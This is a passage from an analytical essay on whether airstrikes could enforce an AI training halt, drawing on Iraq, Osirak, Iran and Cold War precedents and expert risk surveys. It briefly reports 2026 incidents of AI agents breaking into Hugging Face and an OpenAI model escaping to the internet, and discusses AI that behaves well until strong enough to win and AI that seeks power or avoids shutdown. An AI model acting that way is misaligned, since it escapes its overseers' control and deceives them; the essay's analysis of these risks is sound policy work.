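The two errors are connected, because analysts in 2002 worried about another surprise like the one in 1991 and were therefore readier to believe weak evidence. An agency that has just missed a real danger may be the one most likely to report a dangerous project where there is none.

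People who favour acting early often cite the Rhineland, the German territory along the French border that two treaties required Germany to keep free of troops. On 7 March 1936, Hitler sent in a little over 20,000 soldiers. France had a far stronger army but did not send it in. Hitler later said he would have had to withdraw if the French had marched. Many people conclude that a small fight in 1936 could have prevented the Second World War, although nobody can know whether a retreat would have brought Hitler down.

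France had clear proof of the breach in 1936, because German troops marched openly and in uniform into the Rhineland, which a treaty had closed to them. But French intelligence overestimated their strength. It counted police and Nazi party formations as soldiers and arrived at about 295,000 men, which made a response look far more dangerous than it was. The Rhineland is a good argument for enforcing a treaty promptly when someone breaks it openly. It gives no reason to trust secret estimates, since an exaggerated one helped keep France from acting. Hindsight also makes the example more persuasive, because people remember 1936 for what happened in 1939 and forget the crises in which waiting did no harm.

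### Three estimates about one data center

A government that wants to strike an AI project to save lives has to believe three things about it:

- a forbidden cluster exists and is training a model above the limit
- the training would lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls
- that superintelligence would kill people on a vast scale

Suppose a government is 95% sure about the cluster. One adviser puts the chance that this project would produce an uncontrolled superintelligence at 50%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 90%. That makes the overall chance of catastrophe $0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.9$, or about 43%. Another adviser accepts the same satellite pictures but puts those two chances at 2% and 5%, and arrives at about 0.1%. Certainty about the cluster would raise the first adviser's figure to 45% and hardly change the second's.

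Before the Iraq war, everyone knew that nerve gas was lethal. The dispute was about whether Iraq had it and what Saddam would do with it, and the intelligence agencies acknowledged low confidence about when he would use it. With AI, it may be easy to establish that a data center exists, but the claim that the finished system would be lethal is a prediction about something nobody has built.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one in 100 training runs over the limit would lead to disaster, and that an expert panel condemns 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 runs, ten would be dangerous, and the panel would condemn nine of them along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only nine of the 108 condemned runs, or about 8%, would be dangerous.

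Defenders of a halt can answer that few developers would keep training under threat of bombing, and that those who did would probably be trying to build something extraordinary. If half of the forbidden runs were dangerous, the same panel would be right about 90% of the time. This is a fair answer, but a developer might also defy the limit because it doesn't believe in the danger and wants a better chatbot. And no panel could show that it recognises 90% of dangerous runs, because it has never had a confirmed one to practise on.

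### What experts expect

Even sympathetic readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book can be less certain than its authors. *Book Review*, an online review that recommends taking the danger very seriously, calls their claim that superintelligence would kill everyone "probably true". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the book's argument as still open.

Survey estimates of the threat vary widely. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, only about 15% of those invited. One group, asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave a median answer of 5%. Another group, asked only about cases in which people could not control the AI, gave a median of 10%. The first question includes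 every case covered by the second, so its answer should have been at least as high. The wording therefore mattered about as much as the respondents' knowledge.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead had 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) debate their estimates for months in 2022. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The institute later picked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them debate for weeks. At the end, the median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% among the sceptics.

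| Group | People | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2,778 in the whole survey | Extinction or severe, permanent loss of power | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Part of a group of 169 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Part of the same group | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| People chosen for their worry | 11 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | About 20% |
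| People chosen for their doubt | 11 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | About 0.1% |

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field asked why they disagreed about AI risk. More than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they read more, or people who already worry may be more likely to seek out the literature.

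Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't show whose estimate of the extinction risk to trust. The participants in the 2022 forecasting exercise badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. But when the institute checked the results that year, those whose short-term forecasts had been more accurate were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest. Sceptics can no longer safely assume that progress will be slow, but rapid progress is much stronger evidence that a project could reach superintelligence than that it would then kill people.

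These numbers all describe the risk from AI as a whole over decades, but a decision to bomb concerns one project in one month. If the total risk were 5% and 1,000 large projects shared it equally, each would carry a risk of about 0.005%. The risk would surely be concentrated in the most advanced projects, but no survey has estimated any one project's share.

### The AI incidents of 2026

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face and the OpenAI model that reached the internet were real systems, and they showed that an AI can break out of its limits without a person directing it. The incidents are also evidence against relying on developers to notice a problem in a test before it affects anyone else.

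These incidents are weaker evidence that AI would cause human extinction, because in each case people discovered what had happened and could still switch the system off. An agent that breaks into a computer while pursuing a task is skilled and poorly controlled, but the break-in doesn't show that it could defeat every attempt to stop it or that it would have any use for killing people.

The incidents should change someone's mind more if that person thought them unlikely in a world that avoids catastrophe. Suppose a reader had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and such incidents were 95% likely if a catastrophe is coming. If the reader thought them 60% likely even in a world that will turn out fine, because software often misbehaves, the estimate should rise to about 15%. If the reader thought them only 20% likely in such a world, it should rise to about 35%. Sceptics who did not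 write down their expectations beforehand will be tempted to say that they had expected the incidents.

People who believe AI is a threat are tempted to reason more like the analysts who assessed Iraq in 2002. Many of them argue that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. The argument is coherent, and Iraq did hide weapons before 1991. But if good behaviour counts as deception, nothing an AI does can lower the estimate of the threat. A government that planned to act on this argument should first state which results would change its mind, such as finding nothing wrong when a reliable method is used to read a model's aims from its parameters.

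### A visible building compared with hidden weapons

Defenders of strikes reply that Iraq is the wrong comparison, because that war was about weapons nobody could see and one dictator's intentions. A data center with 100,000 chips is physically there to be seen, and its owner's intentions don't matter, because on this theory an uncontrolled superintelligence kills people whatever its makers wanted. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), who is cautious about AI agreements in general, also regards data centers as visible infrastructure and computing power as among the easier things to monitor.

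The reply is largely right about whether the cluster exists. A photograph of a large building is better evidence than Curveball's stories, and several countries could check it independently. Leaving intentions aside also removes a question that intelligence services often get wrong.

Analysts can examine a physical object and still be wrong about its use. American experts measured samples of Iraq's aluminum tubes and agreed that they could be used in a centrifuge, but disagreed about what they were for. After the invasion, soldiers captured two trailers, and the informant Curveball recognised some of the parts in photographs. In May 2003 the CIA described the trailers as probable factories for biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

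A group of AI chips is at least as ambiguous as the aluminum tubes cited in the case for invading Iraq, since it can run existing models or train new ones. Inspectors with access to the machines might be able to tell which it is doing, but not what a new model would be able to do, since the engineers running the project may not know either.

Developers also have reasons to exaggerate. Saddam denied having forbidden weapons but, according to the Iraq Survey Group, wanted Iran to suspect that he still had some. An AI company may want investors to believe that it is close to a breakthrough, and a government may want its rivals to believe the same. An intelligence service that believed such exaggerations would overestimate the threat, as happened with Iraq.

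According to the Arms Control Association, the WMD Commission acknowledged that American intelligence on the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran was not much better than on Iraq's. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* concludes that even the world's three best intelligence services could not supply the accuracy needed for action without an imminent threat. Better intelligence collection could help find data centers, but the more disputed judgments about AI are scientific forecasts, which spies can do little to improve.

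### Proving that nothing is hidden

A halt would also require countries to show that they have no secret projects. Iraq had destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not prove it afterwards. British officials estimated the missing material by extrapolating from inspectors' records, although they had advised that precise figures were inherently difficult to produce. By 2002, ministers were treating the resulting numbers as a standard that Iraq had to meet. The Iraq Inquiry questioned whether ministers' statements had set tests that Iraq could not possibly pass.

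Chips could create the same difficulty. Suppose a country has bought two million of them and can account for 95%. Some of the rest broke, some went to firms that have since closed, and some were miscounted. The missing 5% come to 100,000 chips, enough for a very large forbidden cluster. That many chips running together would use a conspicuous amount of electricity, which makes them easier to look for than germs. But the search would be much harder if the country had divided them among 100 ordinary buildings.

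States can sometimes convince others that they have disarmed. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It admitted to the program in 1993 and opened its sites and records to the IAEA, which found no sign that anything was missing. Convincing outsiders required a government that wanted them to know everything, had kept good records, and had no rival waiting to exploit what inspectors saw.

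Between rivals, as Daley explains, the access that gives one side confidence also exposes the other side's secrets. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Enforcing it would take on-site inspections, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The two countries failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

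Daley thinks the problem may be worse for AI. Records of chip use can reveal valuable methods, and better tools for analysing those records reveal more. Cryptographic techniques might make it possible to verify what a chip has done without disclosing training details. But if the parties hide more to protect their secrets, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand further inspections.

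A country outside the treaty might therefore refuse inspectors for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. It may want to protect its companies' methods, or fear that inspectors will identify targets for an attack. Iraq had some reason for a similar fear in the 1990s, when American intelligence used the UN inspections as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam's security services.

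## Whether bombing would stop the work

The second premise of the argument for force is that a strike would end the work or delay it long enough to matter. If that is false, a government could be right that a data center is dangerous and still gain little by destroying it. No government is known to have bombed a data center to stop a training run, but several have bombed nuclear programmes, and historians know a good deal about how the targeted countries responded.

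### Iraq after Osirak

Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, claimed that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this claim.

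Reiter (2005) argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid on Osiraq did not slow Iraq much, because the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. Even the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA thought the reactor could make 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, so making enough for one bomb could have taken anywhere from eight months to five years. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians who were at the site every day. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods, and France could have cut off the fuel as soon as it noticed.

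After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These numbers are rough. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and the Iraqi memoirs behind much of this history disagree in places. Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the decade, so the programme might have grown anyway, though probably not by as much.

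Iraq also hid the work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants and to design buildings they could repair quickly.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Her article calls the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Reiter, by contrast, cites a former Iraqi scientist who said that Saddam had ordered a weapon in December 1979, which would mean the raid redirected a weapons programme rather than creating one.

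Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case for the raid. He argues that losing the reactor made Iraq switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too hard, and he cites Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 as proof. Reiter replies that Iraqi engineers still had to solve several other problems for either kind of bomb, such as making the explosive lenses that compress the core. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

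The raid's effect on the date of a first Iraqi bomb will stay in dispute, because nobody can know what would have happened without it. It is much clearer that Iraq's effort afterwards was bigger and better hidden. On 17 August 1981, about ten weeks after the raid, the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the bombing had "set back temporarily" Iraq's research but might have increased its interest in getting a weapon, according to an assessment quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspectors it then had to admit finally stopped the programme.

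### Syria and the wider record

The raid on Syria in September 2007 went better for Israel. The reactor at al Kibar, which Syria was building in secret with North Korean help, had not begun to operate. Israeli aircraft wrecked it, and Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Few leaders condemned the attack, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Syria did not rebuild, but the raid is only part of the reason. Syria had depended on a foreign supplier, and four years later it fell into a civil war.

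*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme modestly. Wartime raids achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In Norway, the Allies targeted a single plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. British commandos failed to reach it in 1942. In November 1943, aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs, which set production back by a few months, and saboteurs still had to sink a ferry in 1944 to stop Germany from moving the equipment and the remaining heavy water. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi plants survived because American planners did not know they existed.

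There is little evidence on whether peacetime strikes work. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) points out that there had been only two since 1941, against Iraq and Syria, and scholars still argue about the first. Both targets had put their main facility in one known place. Both also relied on foreigners, who could be scared off. France, for example, declined to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. Governments also choose which sites to attack and presumably prefer the easy ones, so the next strike may work less well than past strikes did on average.

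An earlier dataset, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), covers strikes that governments carried out or seriously considered from 1941 to 2000. The paper found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of foreign condemnation reliably deterred attackers. States attacked when they believed the other side might use the bomb or behave aggressively once it had one. If the same holds for AI, a frightened government may strike even when it is unlikely to stop the project.

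Kreps and Fuhrmann also noted that the strikes that worked came long before the target was close to a weapon, which is when they are hardest to justify under international law. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb a cluster under construction would also mean striking early, when an attack is more likely to work but harder to justify legally.

### Iran from June 2025 to November 2026

By 13 June 2025 Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to an IAEA report described in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's stock contained about $440.9 \times 0.6 = 265$ kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched the stock further.

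Governments disagreed about what Iran meant to do with it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. In March 2025 the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not revived the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said he had no proof of a systematic effort to make a bomb. These statements can all be true, because Netanyahu was describing how fast Iran could build a weapon and the other two were describing whether it had decided to.

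Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon soon estimated a delay of one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

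The estimates differed partly because they measured different things. A country can need years to rebuild a ruined plant but only months to make a bomb, if some of its uranium survived and it has a small working plant somewhere else. None of the people giving estimates had seen inside the damaged halls.

By late 2026, IAEA inspectors still had not seen Iran's bombed nuclear sites. The agency had withdrawn them by the end of June 2025 for their safety, its director general, Rafael Grossi, recalled in Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, and Iran has since let them verify only the Bushehr power plant. In a confidential report described in Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026), the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities". Grossi said he believed the uranium was still at Iran's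 nuclear sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). By November he was more guarded, saying in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026) that the agency cannot say where the material is or what has happened to it.

Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to make their first visit. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, cites a Reuters report that diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels under the city, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed where it is or whether it still works. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that it does not know either.

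On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended, Israel and the United States attacked again. This war had wider aims, and struck Iran's armed forces and senior leaders as well. But the two governments would have had less reason to start it if they had thought the 2025 strikes had settled the nuclear question. In November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would get no access until Iran's conditions were met and the war had ended for good. He suspected that the inspectors wanted to see the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons had worked. According to the IAEA report quoted in Mehr's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد* (2026), Iran also says that talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president keeps threatening further attacks.

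Iran is not known to have built a bomb, so nobody can call the strikes a failure. They destroyed a great deal of equipment, but outsiders lost most of their knowledge of what remained. A coalition that bombed an AI project might get the same result. It would want inspectors to count the surviving chips, and the host country would have strong reason to suspect them of finding targets for the next raid.

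### What a data center loses and keeps

A data center, like a reactor, is large, expensive and fixed in place. But it is harder to put out of action permanently, mainly because so much of an AI project exists as information.

| | Osirak | A data center with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $300 million at the time | About $3 billion for the chips alone |
| Time to build | Agreed in 1975, almost finished in 1981 | Usually a year or two; xAI filled an existing factory building in about four months |
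| Visibility | A distinctive building that inspectors visited | A huge building with a heavy power supply, but similar to data centers that train nothing |
| Replacement parts | One supplier, which refused to rebuild | Chips from very few makers; power and cooling equipment from many |
| What a strike leaves | Scientists, know-how and the fuel already delivered | Engineers, code, saved models and chips elsewhere |

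The cost of the chips is scaled up from the price of 16 H100s given in the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website. The four-month figure is based on Elon Musk's company xAI, which took that long to install 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. A determined government with chips in storage could probably match that speed if it had the electricity.

A model is easy to save. Engineers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Resuming an unfinished run requires several times as much data, because the training software also keeps a record of recent adjustments. Developers save these files regularly because chips often break down. Meta reported 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. If a company had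 copied its saved files to another city, bombing the data center would erase only the training progress made since the last copy.

Bombing a reactor before it starts up can prevent it from producing plutonium. Similarly, a strike could prevent an AI model from being created only if it came before training finished. After that, the developer can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, in any country that has them.

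Skilled people may be harder to replace than the hardware. A note in the draft treaty cites David Luan, then the head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Under the draft, inspectors would interview such researchers and track where they work. Bombing the chips would leave these people free to start again with a grievance and probably a bigger budget, as Jafar had.

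### The strikes on Gulf data centers

In March 2026 Iran hit three Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with missiles and drones, and a month later an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that the Amazon strikes disrupted banks and payment platforms. Iran then named eighteen large technology companies as military targets.

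These attacks show that a country with drones can put such a site out of service at least temporarily, but it is harder to say for how long. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) warns that transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace, but this is a general statement rather than a measurement from the four sites. The Gulf facilities mostly served customers such as banks and hospitals. Iran wanted to punish the companies and the states that hosted them, and had no particular training run to stop.

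An accident in South Korea gives a better idea of recovery. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon shut down about 700 public systems, and a month later officials had not restored them all. The worst loss was a store of civil servants' files that had no copy elsewhere. An AI developer who expected an attack would probably keep copies of its files at another site.

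The strikes did not stop construction in the region. Vogt and Kollars found that security worries had not fully scared off investors, and that Saudi Arabia and Oman were still committing to data centers of several gigawatts.

### How the target shrinks

The largest planned AI campuses are at least as easy to spot as a nuclear reactor, and losing one would cost more. Vogt and Kollars mention an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt campus on 13,000 acres in Montana. A single gigawatt would run about 700,000 H100 chips.

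MIRI's limit is 16 chips. Sixteen H100s come in two servers, draw about as much power as eighteen American homes, and fit in a small room. Three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, and many universities and hospitals could own that many. Police and inspectors can deal with an undeclared room in a member state, but in a country outside the agreement there may be nobody to send, and no sane government would bomb a hospital basement to destroy 24 chips.

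One such room is not much of a danger today, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's ban on training. But if better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the equipment behind a dangerous run will shrink quickly. Suppose that a run now takes 100,000 H100s and five weeks:

| Years from now | H100s needed for the same result in five weeks | Power |
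|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 2 | 11,000 | 16 megawatts |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |
| 6 | 140 | 190 kilowatts |
| 8 | 15 | 21 kilowatts |

On this trend, after eight years a room of computers below the inspection limit could do what now takes a large data center. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, because researchers may run out of easy improvements and some methods help large training runs more than small ones. A superintelligence might also need far more computation than any current model. If it needed a hundred times more, that would add about four years.

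The chips also no longer have to be in one place. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that separate groups of chips could take hundreds of training steps before sharing results, instead of sharing after every step, which reduced communication about 500 times. A year later the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That run took roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, about a seventeenth of what the treaty would ban and a two-thousandth of the 100,000-chip run. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model over ordinary internet connections. Spreading the training over several large campuses is much easier, and Google did so with Gemini Ultra in 2023.

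MIRI's draft treaty addresses both problems. Its ban on research covers distributed training and training with consumer hardware, and it counts networked chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. These rules would slow the shrinkage among members, but they would not bind a non-party that wanted to scatter its chips before an air raid, and the methods for doing so are already published.

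Scattering the computers across a hundred sites would waste computing time, because training would run over slow links, and it would require more staff, any of whom might reveal the project. But a coalition would have to find and attack all of the sites, probably in several cities, to achieve what one raid on a single campus would.

### Delay and the supply of chips

Defenders of a strike can accept nearly all of this and reply that they only need time. Even a delay of a year or two could let safety research advance, or let diplomats persuade the country to join the halt. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, accepts that strikes can gain time and asks what the attacker will do with it. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli institute INSS, notes that waiting can help too, because a hostile government may fall or diplomacy may work, as it did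 with Libya.

The delay a strike causes depends on how fast the target's algorithms improve. Suppose a strike destroys four-fifths of a country's chips and training resumes 18 months later. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the country would then need only a fifth as many chips for the same training run ($3^{1.5} \approx 5.2$), so the surviving chips would be enough. Its researchers would have kept working in the meantime, because the treaty's research ban would not bind them.

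An attacker could repeat the strike, but the halt is meant to last for decades. If the target country rebuilt every 18 months, a thirty-year halt would take twenty strikes, each on a smaller and better hidden target than the last.

Defenders of bombing have a stronger reply, which is that destroyed chips would be hard to replace. Iraq could look for uranium in Brazil, Portugal and Niger, but an AI project that lost its chips would have almost nowhere to buy more. If the coalition included the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, it could refuse to replace them, much as France refused to rebuild Osirak. The draft treaty would create a kind of control that no nuclear supplier has ever had over its market. It would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site and stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

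However, smugglers evade the present controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The upper part of that range would fill the data center in the table. China also makes its own AI chips, though they lag behind TSMC's. A worldwide halt would make smuggling harder, because chips would be scarcer and every member would be counting them.

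Controlling the supply of chips also weakens the case for bombing. If the controls work well, most countries outside the treaty will never collect enough chips to be worth attacking, and the chips they do have will slowly wear out. If the controls work badly, these countries can replace what a raid destroys. Bombing would help most against a country that built up a large stock before the halt, or while it was a treaty member, and then expelled the inspectors. It would have enough chips for a dangerous training run and no way to get more, so destroying them could set it back by years.

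The Belfer Center brief suggests that a country in the early stages of a nuclear programme, which depends on imported technology, may decide after an attack that rebuilding is not worth the effort. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and has more reason to want the weapon. In AI, a small state with a warehouse of imported chips is like the first country. The United States and China are much closer to the second.

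Some supporters of the 2025 strikes on Iran expect the main benefit to be deterring other countries. Matthew Kroenig, an American strategist, argued in a passage quoted in The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* that leaders everywhere must now reckon with the Pentagon if they start an illegal nuclear weapons programme. The article rejects his conclusion. Kroenig may be right about countries that have barely begun, but it will take years to tell, because governments rarely announce that they have given up an idea. Iran itself has shut out the inspectors, and some Iranians want it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

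## What happens when the target has nuclear weapons

The third premise of the argument for force is that the response to a strike would be bearable. The usual precedents understate the likely response because the targets had no nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria did not strike back at once when Israel bombed their reactors, and Iran answered the attacks of June 2025 with missiles. But the largest AI projects are in the United States, which had several thousand nuclear warheads in 2025, and China, which had about 600.

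Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack. In May 2025 India bombed air bases in Pakistan, and that June Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers at their airfields. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. These cases support Yudkowsky's view that a nuclear power might tolerate a limited conventional strike. But both conflicts were already under way, and neither attacker was trying to take away something that the other side's leaders thought would decide their country's future. Several Cold War governments considered an attack with that aim on a country that had nuclear weapons or was about to get them.

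### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. The case for attacking the Soviet Union in that period depended on predicting that the Soviets would soon build their own, and that war would then come anyway and be far worse. *Historical Trends on Preemption* associates this reasoning with Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, and compares it to the view that someone should have stopped Hitler's Germany early.

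The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to offer international control of atomic energy and to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused. In a speech in November 1948, he described three possible futures: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a much more destructive war afterwards, or submission. His plan resembled a halt to AI development backed by airstrikes, since everyone could join the agreement and whoever refused would face force. Ten years later, when both sides had hydrogen bombs, he was leading a British campaign for nuclear disarmament.

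John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an adviser to the American government, was more impatient. According to an article published after his death, he said that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Attacking immediately makes sense if war is certain, because delay only gives the enemy more bombs, but if war is merely possible, an attack makes it certain.

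American planners doubted that an attack would succeed. In May 1949, according to the historian David Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe. The American government also didn't know how long its nuclear monopoly would last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and three weeks later a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

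In April 1950, *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper drafted mainly by Paul Nitze's staff at the State Department, warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. It estimated that the Soviets would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. It nevertheless recommended resisting Moscow "by means short of war". It argued that an American atomic attack would be powerful but would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable.

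American leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it because, as Gentile explains in an article on air power, striking first went against a strong American ideal. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, spoke openly. In 1950 he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if someone gave him the order, and the Air Force suspended him.

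President Eisenhower seriously considered preventive war against the Soviet Union before he rejected it. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race became unbearable, Americans might have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The next year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to provoke war deliberately. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what the winner would do with a starving, ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and his administration soon made that rejection official policy.

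According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward preventive war during the Cold War was much stronger than many scholars had thought. If he is right, a government's public denials are poor evidence of what it will consider when it is frightened.

The 1950 forecast of the number of Soviet bombs was roughly right, as historians now estimate that the Soviet Union had about 150 in 1954. But war did not follow, so the people who thought it inevitable had predicted the technology much better than they predicted how its owners would use it. Defenders of a strike on AI can fairly reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would have no cautious owner to restrain it.

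### Air strike or blockade in Cuba

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned from aerial photographs that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington. Many of his advisers wanted to bomb them at once, and the Joint Chiefs also wanted an invasion. On 21 October, General Walter Sweeney, who would have directed the air strike, told Kennedy that he could expect to destroy at best about 90% of the known missiles. The strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have left a few missiles ready to fire.

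Kennedy chose a naval blockade. It could not remove the missiles already on the island, but it gave Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, time to reconsider, and Kennedy could still order the air strike later. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

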